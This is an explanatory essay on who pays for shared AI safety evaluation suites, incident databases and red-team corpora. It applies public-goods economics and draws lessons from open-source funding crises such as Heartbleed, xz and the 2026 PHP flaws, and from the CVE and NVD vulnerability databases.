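# Who pays for shared AI safety infrastructure when every lab benefits from it

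## What shared AI safety infrastructure is and why labs underpay for it

Shared AI safety infrastructure consists of the evaluation suites, incident databases and red-team corpora that many developers, researchers and regulators use. Labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, use them to look for dangerous abilities before a release and to learn from each other's failures. Many of these resources are free to use, but someone has to pay the people who write the tests, check the reports and maintain the software. A lab can let others pay and still use the resources.

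An evaluation suite is a maintained set of tests that measure what a model can do or how safely it behaves, along with the software to run and score them. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software for testing AI models, and supports a public collection of tests that run on it. Labs can run such tests on their own models, government testers can use them to check the labs, and academics can use them to compare models.

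An incident database is a maintained record of events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, which draws largely on press reports. The database helps developers learn how products similar to theirs failed, and helps researchers and officials look for patterns.

A red-team corpus is a collection of prompts and recorded attempts that testers use to check whether a model's safeguards work. In 2022 Anthropic released nearly 39,000 attempts by paid participants to get harmful output from its language models. Anthropic paid for the work, and any competitor could download the data.

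### Public goods, club goods and free riding

Economists call something a public good when people can use it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for others. The second condition comes from Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 described goods whose consumption by one person "leads to no subtraction" from anyone else's (quoted in Minasian, *The Case of a Pure Public Good*, 1963). *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) applies the term to benchmarks, the tests whose scores people use to compare models. Many groups can use the same benchmark. Benchmarks also benefit many who didn't pay for them, including regulators judging a model's risks and companies deciding which model to buy.

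A club good is something that many can share but from which its owners can exclude non-payers. James Buchanan introduced the category in 1965, and Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, gives the examples of swimming pools and sports clubs, where members split the cost and keep everyone else out. Parts of the AI infrastructure could work like that. The owner of a test suite can keep the questions private and charge labs for each run. Privacy also helps keep the test useful, since published questions leak into training data and then, Esposito and Zhang argue, no longer distinguish between models. A red-team corpus is similar, because few people want to give attackers a tested set of attacks.

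An incident database would work poorly as a members-only service because it would lose many of the readers it exists for, and probably many of the people who send in reports. Even a private evaluation suite benefits outsiders considerably, because everyone can learn from the scores once they are public.

Free riding means benefiting from a shared resource while leaving its cost to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that make it tempting: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member's own contribution probably costs that member more than it returns to them, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. Mancur Olson's 1965 book on collective action, the first book-length study of the problem, argued that free riding gets worse as groups grow.

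That should be mildly encouraging, since there are only a handful of leading labs. Buchanan was more hopeful. In Marciano's account, he thought that people in small groups adjust to what the others do and may share a cost without a government making them. Samuelson thought this was utopian. He wrote that everyone has a selfish interest in pretending to want the shared good less than they do, and concluded that the state had to step in.

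### Five labs and a $10 million suite

Suppose an evaluation suite costs $10 million a year and is worth $4 million a year to each of five labs. Together the labs gain $20 million from $10 million of spending, so as a group they should fund it. But when one lab contributes a dollar, it gets back only 40 cents of the $2 in value that dollar produces, and the other $1.60 goes to its competitors.

No lab will buy the suite alone, because it would spend $10 million to get $4 million of benefit. If all five labs split the bill, each pays $2 million and comes out $2 million ahead. But if one lab drops out and the other four continue at $2.5 million each, the lab that left still gets its $4 million of benefit and pays nothing. The other four are still $1.5 million ahead, so they have a reason to continue, though a weaker one.

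| Labs paying | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each lab that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | none outside |
| 4 | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | $4 million |
| 3 | $3.33 million | $0.67 million | $4 million |
| 2 | $5.0 million | loss of $1 million | $4 million, while the suite lasts |
| 1 | $10.0 million | loss of $6 million | $4 million, while the suite lasts |

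With two payers left, each is paying $5 million for something worth $4 million to it. Both stop, and the suite closes.

In the third row, however, a lab in a group of three payers should keep paying if the suite is all or nothing. If it left, the other two would quit, and it would lose its own gain of $670,000. Three labs paying while two free ride is therefore stable, at least in theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes more generally that contributing can be the selfish choice when contributors are few and the good matters enough.

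This outcome is unreliable because every lab would rather be one of the two outside, so each has a reason to wait for the others to commit first. A pledge that binds only if others sign is one way around this. The margin is also thin, because a lab whose benefit falls from $4 million to $3 million would drop out, and nobody outside that lab can check which figure is true. What the encyclopedia calls the "sucker effect", a reluctance to contribute while others ride free, can also stop people from paying even when paying would leave them better off. That finding is about people, and a company's finance department may or may not be less affected.

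If the suite can instead grow or shrink a dollar at a time, each lab loses 60 cents on every dollar it gives and does best by giving nothing. Esposito and Zhang give a more general version of this case. They write *V* for the value of a valid benchmark to society and α for the share of that value that a private producer captures. Society gains from more investment until the next dollar adds only a dollar to *V*. The private producer stops earlier, when the next dollar adds only a dollar to α times *V*. If we count only the value to the five labs, α is one fifth, and a lab will put in its next dollar only if that dollar brings the group at least $5. If we also count the value to regulators, customers and the public, α is smaller still.

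The proof assumes that α is below one, which is hard to dispute, but it does not show how large the shortfall is. Direct evidence that labs underpay is weaker than the theory. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted AI safety research to be given higher priority. The question covered safety research as a whole, and wanting more of it does not measure the shortfall in shared tests and databases.

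### Why a lab might pay anyway

Real labs don't benefit equally. If one lab gets $12 million of the $20 million benefit and the other four get $2 million each, the large lab will buy the suite by itself and come out $2 million ahead. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". A large enough benefit to a single lab is probably the most reliable reason to pay, since it requires no agreement with anyone, and it may help explain why individual labs sometimes release tools and data for free.

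One drawback of this arrangement is that the large lab gets only 60% of the gain, so it will add a new test only if the test is worth about $1.67 to the group for each dollar it costs. Many tests that are worth more than they cost won't meet that threshold. Another drawback is single-funder dependence, which means the lab's managers can close the suite whenever they choose.

Reputation can give labs some reason to contribute. In the example, a fifth lab that joins the other four gives up $2 million a year, so the improvement to its reputation has to be worth at least that much. The wish to look good is a stronger motive among five labs than among five hundred, if companies behave like the people in the experiments that the encyclopedia cites. But praise tends to follow announcements, so reputation is a poor way to sustain funding in later years. Olson suggested attaching private benefits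 to contributing, as unions do when they offer members cheaper insurance. A group of labs could give its members early access to new tests, for example.

A lab may also pay to influence the tests. Esposito and Zhang model a firm that spends money to tilt a benchmark toward what its own models do well. This spending brings a higher return when more depends on the scores and when the benchmark's designers are easier to influence. The firm can tilt the benchmark without changing the scoring, by influencing which abilities the suite covers or by getting an inconvenient test retired early.

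This motive brings in real money but undermines the work that money pays for. Esposito and Zhang call this the normal condition of evaluation wherever a product's makers control or fund its tests. Their model shows only that the temptation exists, which is a weaker claim but still reason enough for anyone designing a funding body to plan for it.

Finally, a lab might fear an accident at another lab. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks and so has a commercial interest in the subject, compares this to nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other", because the public held the whole industry responsible for one operator's failure. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their operators, and a mutual insurer that sells policies only to the institute's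 members. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. Federal regulators backed it with the power to revoke licences, so it was never purely voluntary.

Suppose this fear raises the suite's value to each of the five labs from $4 million to $6 million. Two labs paying $5 million each would now gain more than they spend, so the arrangement can survive with fewer members. But no lab will pay for the suite alone, and the fifth lab still gains more by staying out ($6 million) than by joining ($4 million). Fear makes the suite more valuable to free riders too, because an industry's reputation is a public good, so a careless lab benefits from the trust that careful labs have earned.

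The timing of the nuclear case is also discouraging. A 1975 change in the law had already made every operator liable for a share of the losses from another operator's major accident, payable only afterwards. Trout points out that the operators still created no effective body of their own until the accident happened.

### Building and upkeep

The five labs face a bill every year, and the fact that it recurs matters as much as its size. Somebody builds a resource once, by writing the first tests, designing the database or recruiting people to attack the model. Upkeep is the recurring cost of keeping it accurate, available and useful after that.

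Evaluation suites wear out quickly. A question distinguishes between models only while its difficulty is close to what the best models can manage. As models improve, questions stop being informative, starting with the easiest. Leaked questions also stop being informative. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding on which models passed human performance within eighteen months of its introduction. They model a suite's validity next year as this year's validity, minus a share lost to better models and leaked questions, plus whatever renewal adds.

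If that loss were 30% a year and nobody renewed the suite, about a third of its value would remain after three years, so a suite worth $4 million to each lab at launch would be worth about $1.4 million. Renewal also gets more expensive over time, because the replacement questions have to challenge stronger models and fewer experts can write them. A lab that trains its models toward a test makes it somewhat less useful to everyone else, so the suite doesn't quite fit the textbook definition of a public good.

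Esposito and Zhang write only about evaluation suites, but red-team corpora and incident databases also go out of date. Developers patch the holes that an old red-team corpus exposes, and attackers move on to new techniques. An incident database that takes no new reports ends up covering only old incidents.

Donors nonetheless have reasons to prefer building new resources to maintaining existing ones, although there is little direct evidence on how they behave toward AI safety resources. A donor who pays for a new test suite can point to it, while one who pays for its fourth year of upkeep helps prevent a decline that few people would have noticed at first. Upkeep also has no natural last payment, and a donor who takes it on may find nobody willing to take it over. Labs have a further reason to fund building, since they probably have the most influence while the designers are still choosing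 what to test. The standard warning from outside AI is OpenSSL, encryption software that much of the web used while hardly anyone paid to maintain it.

Upkeep also makes the labs face the five-lab problem again every year. This repetition lets them threaten to stop paying if one of them defects. But to carry out that threat, the four payers would each have to give up $1.5 million a year to deprive the fifth lab of $4 million, so the fifth lab has reason to doubt that they would do it.

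Three arrangements could cover the yearly cost. Member labs could fund and govern a consortium by agreement, but payment would depend on their continuing to agree. A government could pay from its budget, which would spread the cost over taxpayers, but the next budget could cut the funding. A levy would legally require a defined group of companies to pay for a defined purpose, and somebody would have to collect the money and penalise companies that refuse.

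## Spotting a funding failure early: lessons from open-source software

Open-source software has had the same funding problem for decades. Anyone may copy and use the code for free, and large companies build products on it. Its maintainers review changes, fix flaws and publish new versions, often without pay. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of business customers, 60% of maintainers described themselves as unpaid hobbyists.

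Four warning signs recur in the best-known failures: very few maintainers, no funding for upkeep, a rising workload, and companies that depend on the project but pay nothing. Outsiders could usually see some of these signs before anything went wrong. But the signs are common, as the survey suggests, and plenty of thinly staffed projects never cause an emergency. The signs are therefore more useful for choosing which projects to examine than for predicting which will fail.

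### OpenSSL and Heartbleed

OpenSSL encrypts traffic between web browsers and servers. In April 2014 its developers disclosed a flaw, nicknamed Heartbleed, in a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive the contents of nearby server memory, possibly including passwords or encryption keys. The internet-monitoring company Netcraft estimated that about half a million websites were vulnerable. The flaw had been in published versions of OpenSSL for two years.

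Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, described its finances days later in a blog post called *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride*. Donations came to about $2,000 a year. Consulting brought in more, though never $1 million in a year, and that money paid for work the clients wanted done. Only one developer worked on OpenSSL full time, and Marquess thought it needed at least six. A week of worldwide headlines brought in about $9,000 from roughly 200 donors.

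Consulting income can make a project's accounts look healthier than its maintenance budget is. OpenSSL had revenue and customers but almost no money for checking old code. An AI evaluation suite funded by contracts for new tests could also have almost no money for checking its old ones.

### Log4j, xz and the limits of volunteers

Log4j is a tool that Java programs use to record events. In December 2021 its developers disclosed that attackers could make a vulnerable program fetch and run their code by getting it to record a certain line of text, for example by typing it as a username. Ralph Goers, one of the main developers, had a full-time job as a software architect and worked on Log4j in his spare time. Another maintainer, Volkan Yazıcı, complained that critics were attacking the team over unpaid work on a feature its members disliked but had kept to avoid breaking older systems.

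Many companies didn't know they were running Log4j, because it came inside other products. That makes the fourth sign hard to act on, since a company can't support software it doesn't know it has. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the episode, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

Log4j belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts hundreds of projects and leaves most of the programming to volunteers. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, gives Apache's 2024 income as $2.4 million, less than 1% of the $292 million the Linux Foundation brought in. The comparison is rough, because the Linux Foundation hosts shared software projects for its corporate members and also earns money from conferences and training. Still, it suggests that a large total for open source as a whole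 is a poor guide to any one project's funding.

The xz case shows a different danger. Most Linux systems include xz, a set of file-compression tools that Lasse Collin had maintained more or less alone. In 2022, when people complained about slow progress, Collin mentioned long-term mental health problems and reminded them that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Some of them urged him to hand the work to someone else. A helpful contributor using the name Jia Tan gradually took on more of the work and became a co-maintainer.

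In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, hidden code that would have let its author take control of affected machines. Jia Tan had added it after more than two years of useful contributions, and the accounts that pressed Collin to step back were probably part of the same operation. The backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux systems.

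Here the shortage of maintainers gave an attacker a way in, and Freund caught the attack largely by luck. The same approach could work on AI safety resources. Offering free help to an exhausted maintainer might be a cheaper way to tilt a benchmark than the spending Esposito and Zhang model. A paid, vetted second maintainer would protect against this and share the work.

### The PHP crisis of 2026

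The programming language PHP runs about 71% of websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. The PHP Foundation, which pays developers to work on the language, received $730,534 in 2025. Its director, Elizabeth Barron, called it under-funded in Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). She was its only full-time employee, working with 14 mostly part-time contractors. The Foundation's most expensive company membership costs $100,000 a year, so about seven more companies paying that much would double its income.

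The income figure comes from Bergmann's *Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP* (2026), which compares it with the €108 million that Germany is spending to move its federal websites onto a PHP application. Bergmann does not argue from these numbers that PHP deserves better treatment, but they show how a government can budget generously for an application while the language it is written in depends on sponsors. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency did pay for an audit of PHP in 2024, so the country was not simply a free rider.

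That audit was the first by outsiders in years. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) reports that the budget covered only the most critical parts of the code, where the auditors found 27 issues. While fixing one, a Foundation developer noticed signs of a deeper problem. If a request hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, it could leave behind half-built data that PHP might later treat as valid.

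Nobody could find a practical way to exploit the flaw at the time. The security team drew up several fixes, but each had a drawback. One would have broken older programs, another could have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and a third needed changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both the way the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

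Public warnings appeared just before the emergency. On 30 September 2026, *2027 Applications for Contractors are Open* (Barron, 2026) asked for developers to help with parts of PHP that were unmaintained or short of resources. On 14 October, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) described a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time, and asked companies for money.

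By then the team knew how serious the old problem was. On 11 August a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP, had shown how to use it to run code on a server without logging in, and OpenAI had reported the same underlying flaw that day. The Foundation assigned several people to the repair full time. It planned to release the fix on 22 October, but news of the flaws leaked two days earlier. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake, and the Foundation brought the release forward by a day.

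Nearly 70% of websites needed the PHP update, according to Krebs (*Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, 2026). EU cybersecurity officials told organisations to take their sites offline if they could not apply it (Marchandon, *Explainer-What is PHP and why did it take government websites offline?*, 2026). Finland suspended online government services, and the Dutch cybersecurity agency and Oxford City Council temporarily closed their websites (Xinhua, *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe*, 2026).

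*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) concluded nine days later that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. But *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that another serious flaw had become public two days after the October patches. Users had to wait until November for the fix. That month, PHP's developers released patches for seven critical flaws. One of the patches addressed an incomplete fix from October, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

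Quintin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that systems like PHP depend on a few volunteers working in their free time, and that corporations should contribute money and people.

A lack of funding is only part of the explanation. PHP had some paid developers. One found the first trace of the flaw, and others later fixed it. In between, the security team lost months because it could not choose between imperfect repairs. More staff might have settled the argument sooner by testing the options, but money would not have changed the team's rule of deciding by consensus. The team has since begun moving toward majority decisions.

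So a funder should also look for known problems that go unfixed for a long time. Outsiders could not have seen this one, because security teams keep flaws secret until a fix is ready. Anyone paying for a private evaluation suite or red-team corpus will have the same difficulty, and may want the right to ask, in confidence, how long the oldest serious problem has gone unfixed.

### How AI raised the upkeep bill

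Finding a security flaw used to take a skilled person a lot of time, which limited how many reports a small team received. AI has made reports much easier to produce, but maintainers still have to decide what to do with each one.

OpenSSL's team said its security inbox went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). If each message took three hours to check, the monthly work would rise from 27 hours to 210, more than one full-time job, not counting the time needed to fix anything.

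At first the main problem was bad reports. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended the project's bug bounty in January 2026. The bounty paid people who reported real security flaws, but it also gave people a reason to submit AI-generated reports in the hope that one would pay. Stenberg wrote that fewer than one in twenty submissions in 2025 were real.

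Then the reports got better. Christopher Robinson, the chief security architect at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), told Poireault that the change came in spring 2026, after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. Better reports brought a different kind of work, because a maintainer can reject a false report, but someone has to fix a real flaw, test the repair and publish it. Several researchers using the same tool may also report the same flaw. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that such duplicates had made the Linux kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

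The increase extends beyond a few famous projects. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*, a page about a programme that places security engineers in open-source projects, gives figures for several others. Drupal, a system for building websites, issued 256 security advisories in the five months from June 2026, more than in the previous two and a half years. Published flaws in software for the languages Erlang and Elixir rose from one in January to 80 in August.

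AI can take over some of the sorting. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. An average of 16 or 17 reports per project is far more manageable, but the maintainers still have to deal with them. PHP's security team uses AI to validate reports and group duplicates, and a person makes each decision.

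A budget based on last year's workload can therefore be badly wrong. *Who pays for the next pull request review?* (Robertson, 2026) recommends that open-source budgets include a separate item for reviewing proposed code changes. The equivalent for AI resources would be a separate item for checking submissions, especially for incident databases that accept reports from the public.

### What the rescues paid for and how long they lasted

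Large sums have usually come after a security scare. Less than three weeks after Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, in which technology companies pooled money for neglected software. After the Log4j flaw, the White House called companies together, and the Linux Foundation's OpenSSF published a plan to improve open-source security. Before the plan came out, Google and Microsoft had started Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that gives grants for security work.

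The latest warning was about AI. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced grants from AI and cloud companies to help maintainers handle the large number of security findings. In May, Alpha-Omega began paying for security engineers who work inside open-source projects.

| Rescue | Sum | Payers | Term | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Infrastructure Initiative, 2014 | $3.9 million pledged at launch | 13 technology companies, each giving $100,000 a year | Three years | Full-time OpenSSL developers, an audit of OpenSSL, and work on other neglected projects |
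| OpenSSF plan, 2022 | About $150 million sought and just over $30 million pledged | Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware | Two years | Ten proposed areas of work, including audits, training and emergency response |
| Alpha-Omega, since 2022 | $5 million at launch; more than $20 million granted by March 2026 | Google and Microsoft at first, joined by six other backers | No end date | More than 70 grants, including for audits and security staff |
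| March 2026 grants | $12.5 million | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | None announced | Tools and help for maintainers dealing with AI-found flaws |
| Engineers in residence, since May 2026 | Grants from Alpha-Omega | Alpha-Omega's backers | Six months, then renewed for six more | 26 engineers across 11 groups of projects |

The Core Infrastructure Initiative did a lot for OpenSSL. James Walden studied OpenSSL's records in 2020 and found that by the end of 2016 its developers were making three times as many changes a month, had fixed 91 vulnerabilities, and had made the code considerably less complex. The benefits outlasted the news coverage, and the initiative continued until OpenSSF absorbed it in 2020.

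The initiative also tried to identify other projects at risk of a failure like OpenSSL's. In 2015 its researchers scored software packages by risk, using signs such as few recent contributors, wide use, exposure to the internet and past flaws. This was a sensible way to build a watch list, but somebody has to keep paying to update the list and act on it. The Log4j emergency came in 2021, in a project that still relied on spare-time work.

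The OpenSSF plan called for $150 million, but the pledges at its launch covered about a fifth of that. A project that hired staff as if the full amount were available would have been in trouble, even though the pledges were large by the standards of open-source security and several times what the Core Infrastructure Initiative began with.

Alpha-Omega has the best claim to have kept its funding after the alarm that prompted it faded. It was still making grants four years after it started, and Amazon Web Services, a backer in earlier years, gave another $2.5 million in March 2026. But that money came in response to a new threat, so it is hard to tell how much of the support reflects steady commitment. Nobody has yet seen whether the companies would keep paying through several years without a new threat.

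The March grants are especially relevant here because the donors include leading AI labs that paid into a shared fund despite competing with each other. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google and Google DeepMind have the same parent company, so the seven named donors represent five corporate groups. If the five groups had contributed equally, each would have paid $2.5 million, which is what Amazon gave. Meta and the Chinese AI developers are not among the donors, although they may support open-source security in other ways.

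The labs also had a private reason to contribute. They sell models that find security flaws, and would look bad if reports from those models overwhelmed the maintainers of software the labs use. They may have no similar reason to fund an incident database, which mostly draws attention to their mistakes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, warned in the announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem", and emphasised OpenSSF's ability to support overworked maintainers directly.

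The engineers in residence provide that kind of support by checking findings, helping write fixes and responding to emergencies. Alpha-Omega projects that they will deal with about 7,300 findings in six months, or roughly 11 a week each. The projection is extrapolated from two-week surveys of the engineers, so it is only a rough estimate of their workload, and it does not measure how much safer the software became.

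PHP was one of the projects that got help. In May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant from Alpha-Omega, which it used to set up a new security team. The team was already at work when Calif sent in its report in August. PHP Architect's podcast episode *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks* presents this as a case where funding prepared PHP for the crisis. That seems right about the response, though the Foundation had known of the underlying problem for two years.

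Short terms are the main weakness of this programme. Six months is enough to clear a backlog, but a project may hesitate to rely on an engineer who could leave when the term ends. In September the PHP Foundation added another engineer to handle the extra reports, and *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) described the appointment as short-term. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, all 26 would cost $5.2 million a year, and the $12.5 million would last less than two and a half years even if Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF spent it on nothing else.

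Headline sums can also combine cash with non-cash support. GitHub runs a separate Secure Open Source Fund, and GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announced another $5.5 million for it in "Azure credits and funding". Azure is a cloud computing service run by Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Each project in one round was due to get $10,000 in cash, $100,000 in Azure credits, and three weeks of security training. The credits help a project that needs computing power, but they don't pay a maintainer's rent. AI labs may similarly offer free model access to people who run evaluation suites, and a budget should count this separately from money for salaries.

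### Akrites, Athena and Lightwell

Companies also launched several coalitions in 2026 to fix open-source flaws faster. The coalitions differ in who runs them, which affects who is likely to get a fix first.

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell in May with $5 billion in backing. That is 400 times the March grants, although the figure probably covers much more than repairing open-source code. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that the project's mission is to serve Red Hat's enterprise customers where the versions they use are at risk. The project is therefore designed to put those customers first, and their fees presumably help pay for the work in the long run.

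Athena comes from Chainguard, a company that sells secured versions of open-source software. Its security chief, Quincy Castro, said that banks had used AI to find vulnerabilities they were not equipped to fix, and then asked Chainguard for help. These customers can pay, which gives Chainguard a commercial reason to look after them before anyone else.

The Linux Foundation announced Akrites at the end of June. The foundation is a nonprofit whose member companies pay dues, so it has less reason than a vendor to favour particular customers. Its members might still want to see fixes early, and they can have good reason to, because companies that distribute software need time to prepare an update before attackers learn about the flaw.

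The order matters because publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In the PHP crisis, at about 3 a.m. on 21 October, the internet services company Cloudflare put protective filters in place for websites using its service, hours before PHP released its patches. Other sites had to wait or go offline. A coalition should be judged on whether it sends each repair back to the original project, and how soon. Sending repairs back promptly lets people who paid nothing benefit too, while keeping them for customers turns a public good into a club good.

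This helps explain why Lightwell could attract so much more money than a general appeal. But companies pay a vendor to protect the software they use, and what they ask for may not include obscure code that everyone relies on. AI labs could likewise buy private testing from contractors while the shared suites remain underfunded.

### Does more money improve security?

The evidence that funding makes open-source software safer is thin. *O$$ security* (Messieh, 2024) presents a study by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, that looked for a correlation between funding and security practices across many projects. The study was a proof of concept, meant to test whether this method could answer the question.

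A correlation of this kind is hard to interpret. Good practices may attract donations rather than result from them. Donors may also give to projects that have just had a scare, which would make funding look useless or even harmful. And security practices are only an indirect measure of safety. A project can require a second person to approve each change and still miss a serious flaw, as OpenSSL did when a reviewer approved the code that contained Heartbleed.

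Counting known flaws is no better. GitHub reports that the 138 projects in its fund have issued 191 new CVEs, the standard identifiers for publicly known software flaws. This could mean that the projects became better at finding flaws, or that they had a lot of them. Walden concluded that OpenSSL's low count before Heartbleed was falsely reassuring, because few people had been looking for flaws.

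Walden's study gives better evidence than a comparison of many projects at one moment, because it tracks a single project before and after new money arrived. But Heartbleed also brought attention and new volunteers, so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to the money. A funder could find out by choosing at random among equally needy projects and comparing the funded ones with the rest a few years later. The engineers in residence would have been a good opportunity to do this.

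Until someone does that, it is safer to judge funding by whether it produces specific work. The case for paying someone to read OpenSSL's 70 messages a month is that somebody has to read them and needs enough time to do it. That holds whether or not budgets are statistically linked to breaches.

### Charging the heaviest users

In September 2025 the organisations behind several package registries published a joint statement called *Open Infrastructure is Not Free*. Registries, such as PyPI for Python and Maven Central for Java, are sites from which programmers and automated systems download open-source code. The signatories wrote that companies were using these services on a commercial scale while a few organisations paid for them, and that automated systems, including AI tools, were adding to the load.

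They wanted to keep access free for ordinary users. For heavy commercial users, they suggested partnerships, paid tiers with faster or more reliable service, and extra products such as usage statistics. This is practical because use is very uneven. Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, reported in 2024 that 1% of internet addresses accounted for 83% of the traffic. A registry could keep access free for almost all its users and still recover much of its cost.

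The statement was a request and did not set prices. If a registry charged by download, companies could store copies of the packages they use most, which would reduce the registry's costs but also its fee income. Download fees also wouldn't help the people who write the packages unless the registry passed some of the money on to them.

A registry can charge because every download goes through its servers. OpenSSL's developers don't have that control because each copy runs on someone else's machine. Similarly, the operator of a privately hosted AI safety evaluation suite can charge by use, while the maintainers of a red-team corpus that anyone can download need another source of funding.

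## Avoiding dependence on one payer: lessons from vulnerability databases

Most of the open-source projects described above had many users but almost nobody paying for them. The US government has funded the two main public databases of software flaws all along, yet both still ran into serious trouble. The CVE Program, which gives each publicly known flaw a standard identifier, came within hours of losing its funding in April 2025. Work at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds details to CVE records, slowed almost to a halt in February 2024, and the NVD now adds details to only some of them.

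Both databases are free, and companies around the world have built security products on them. They are probably the closest precedent for a public database of AI incidents, which would also need people to check and describe reports whose volume nobody controls.

### How a flaw gets its number

Each identifier consists of the letters CVE, a year and a number. CVE-2024-43573, for example, identifies a flaw in Windows that Microsoft fixed in 2024. Usually, somebody finds a flaw and reports it to the company that makes the software. If that company is a CVE Numbering Authority, it can assign the identifier itself. It then writes a short record describing the flaw and the affected products, and publishes it on the CVE List, normally once a fix is ready.

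More than 530 organisations can assign CVE identifiers to software flaws, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. They include software vendors, research groups and national cybersecurity agencies, and each covers its own area. If no other authority covers a flaw, the finder can request an identifier from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, through a form on MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* page. MITRE also runs the program day to day under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

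The NVD belongs to a different agency, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The department's Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) describes how the NVD processes records. Software copies each new record from the CVE List within about an hour. Analysts then add a severity score, the type of programming mistake, useful links and an "applicability statement", which is a machine-readable list of the affected products and versions. Security software can compare that list with what an organisation has installed and flag matches. The scores and applicability statements take about 80% of the time spent on each record.

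| Step | Who does the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and reporting a flaw | Researchers, companies and volunteers | Their employers, bug bounties or nobody |
| Assigning the identifier and writing the record | More than 530 numbering authorities | Each authority covers its own costs |
| Running the CVE List and handling flaws nobody else covers | MITRE | CISA |
| Adding scores and product lists in the NVD | Contractors working for NIST | NIST, with about half the money coming from CISA in 2023 |
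| Adding scores and priority ratings in a separate CISA programme, since May 2024 | Contractors working for CISA | CISA |

The companies in the second row do a lot of unpaid work. If each of the 48,171 records published in 2025 took two hours to write at $100 an hour, the total cost was about $9.6 million, more than the NVD's whole 2023 budget of roughly $7.6 million.

Companies probably accept this cost because participating lets them decide how to describe flaws in their own products and when to publish. This control is the kind of private benefit Olson recommended, but it also creates a conflict of interest. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the program's participants were supplying their own severity scores. NIST officials said these scores might be biased but gave the Office of Inspector General no evidence of bias.

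### Why the NVD fell behind

NIST relied almost entirely on one contractor for its analysts. The contract was open only to small businesses, and in January 2021 a larger company bought the contractor. By July 2022 NIST's managers knew that the contractor could not compete for the renewal, which gave them about 19 months to replace it. They signed a new contract in May 2024, three months after the old one lapsed, and the new analysts did not finish training until November.

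At the same time, the NVD lost its funding from CISA, which had contributed nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year and gave nothing in 2024. The Office of Inspector General writes that the official in charge of the NVD was unwilling to ask for more money, and that NIST's leaders transferred extra funds only after the work had stopped for more than a month. NIST disputes this, saying that the division did ask for money and that the budget for NIST's laboratories fell by about $20 million that year. It says it found one-off sums of $2.285 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025, which replaced about 60% and 53% of CISA's contribution.

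Having two payers therefore did not protect the NVD, because CISA could stop paying at the end of any year and NIST could replace only part of CISA's contribution. Anyone designing joint funding for an AI resource should ask whether the others could fund the essential work if one payer left.

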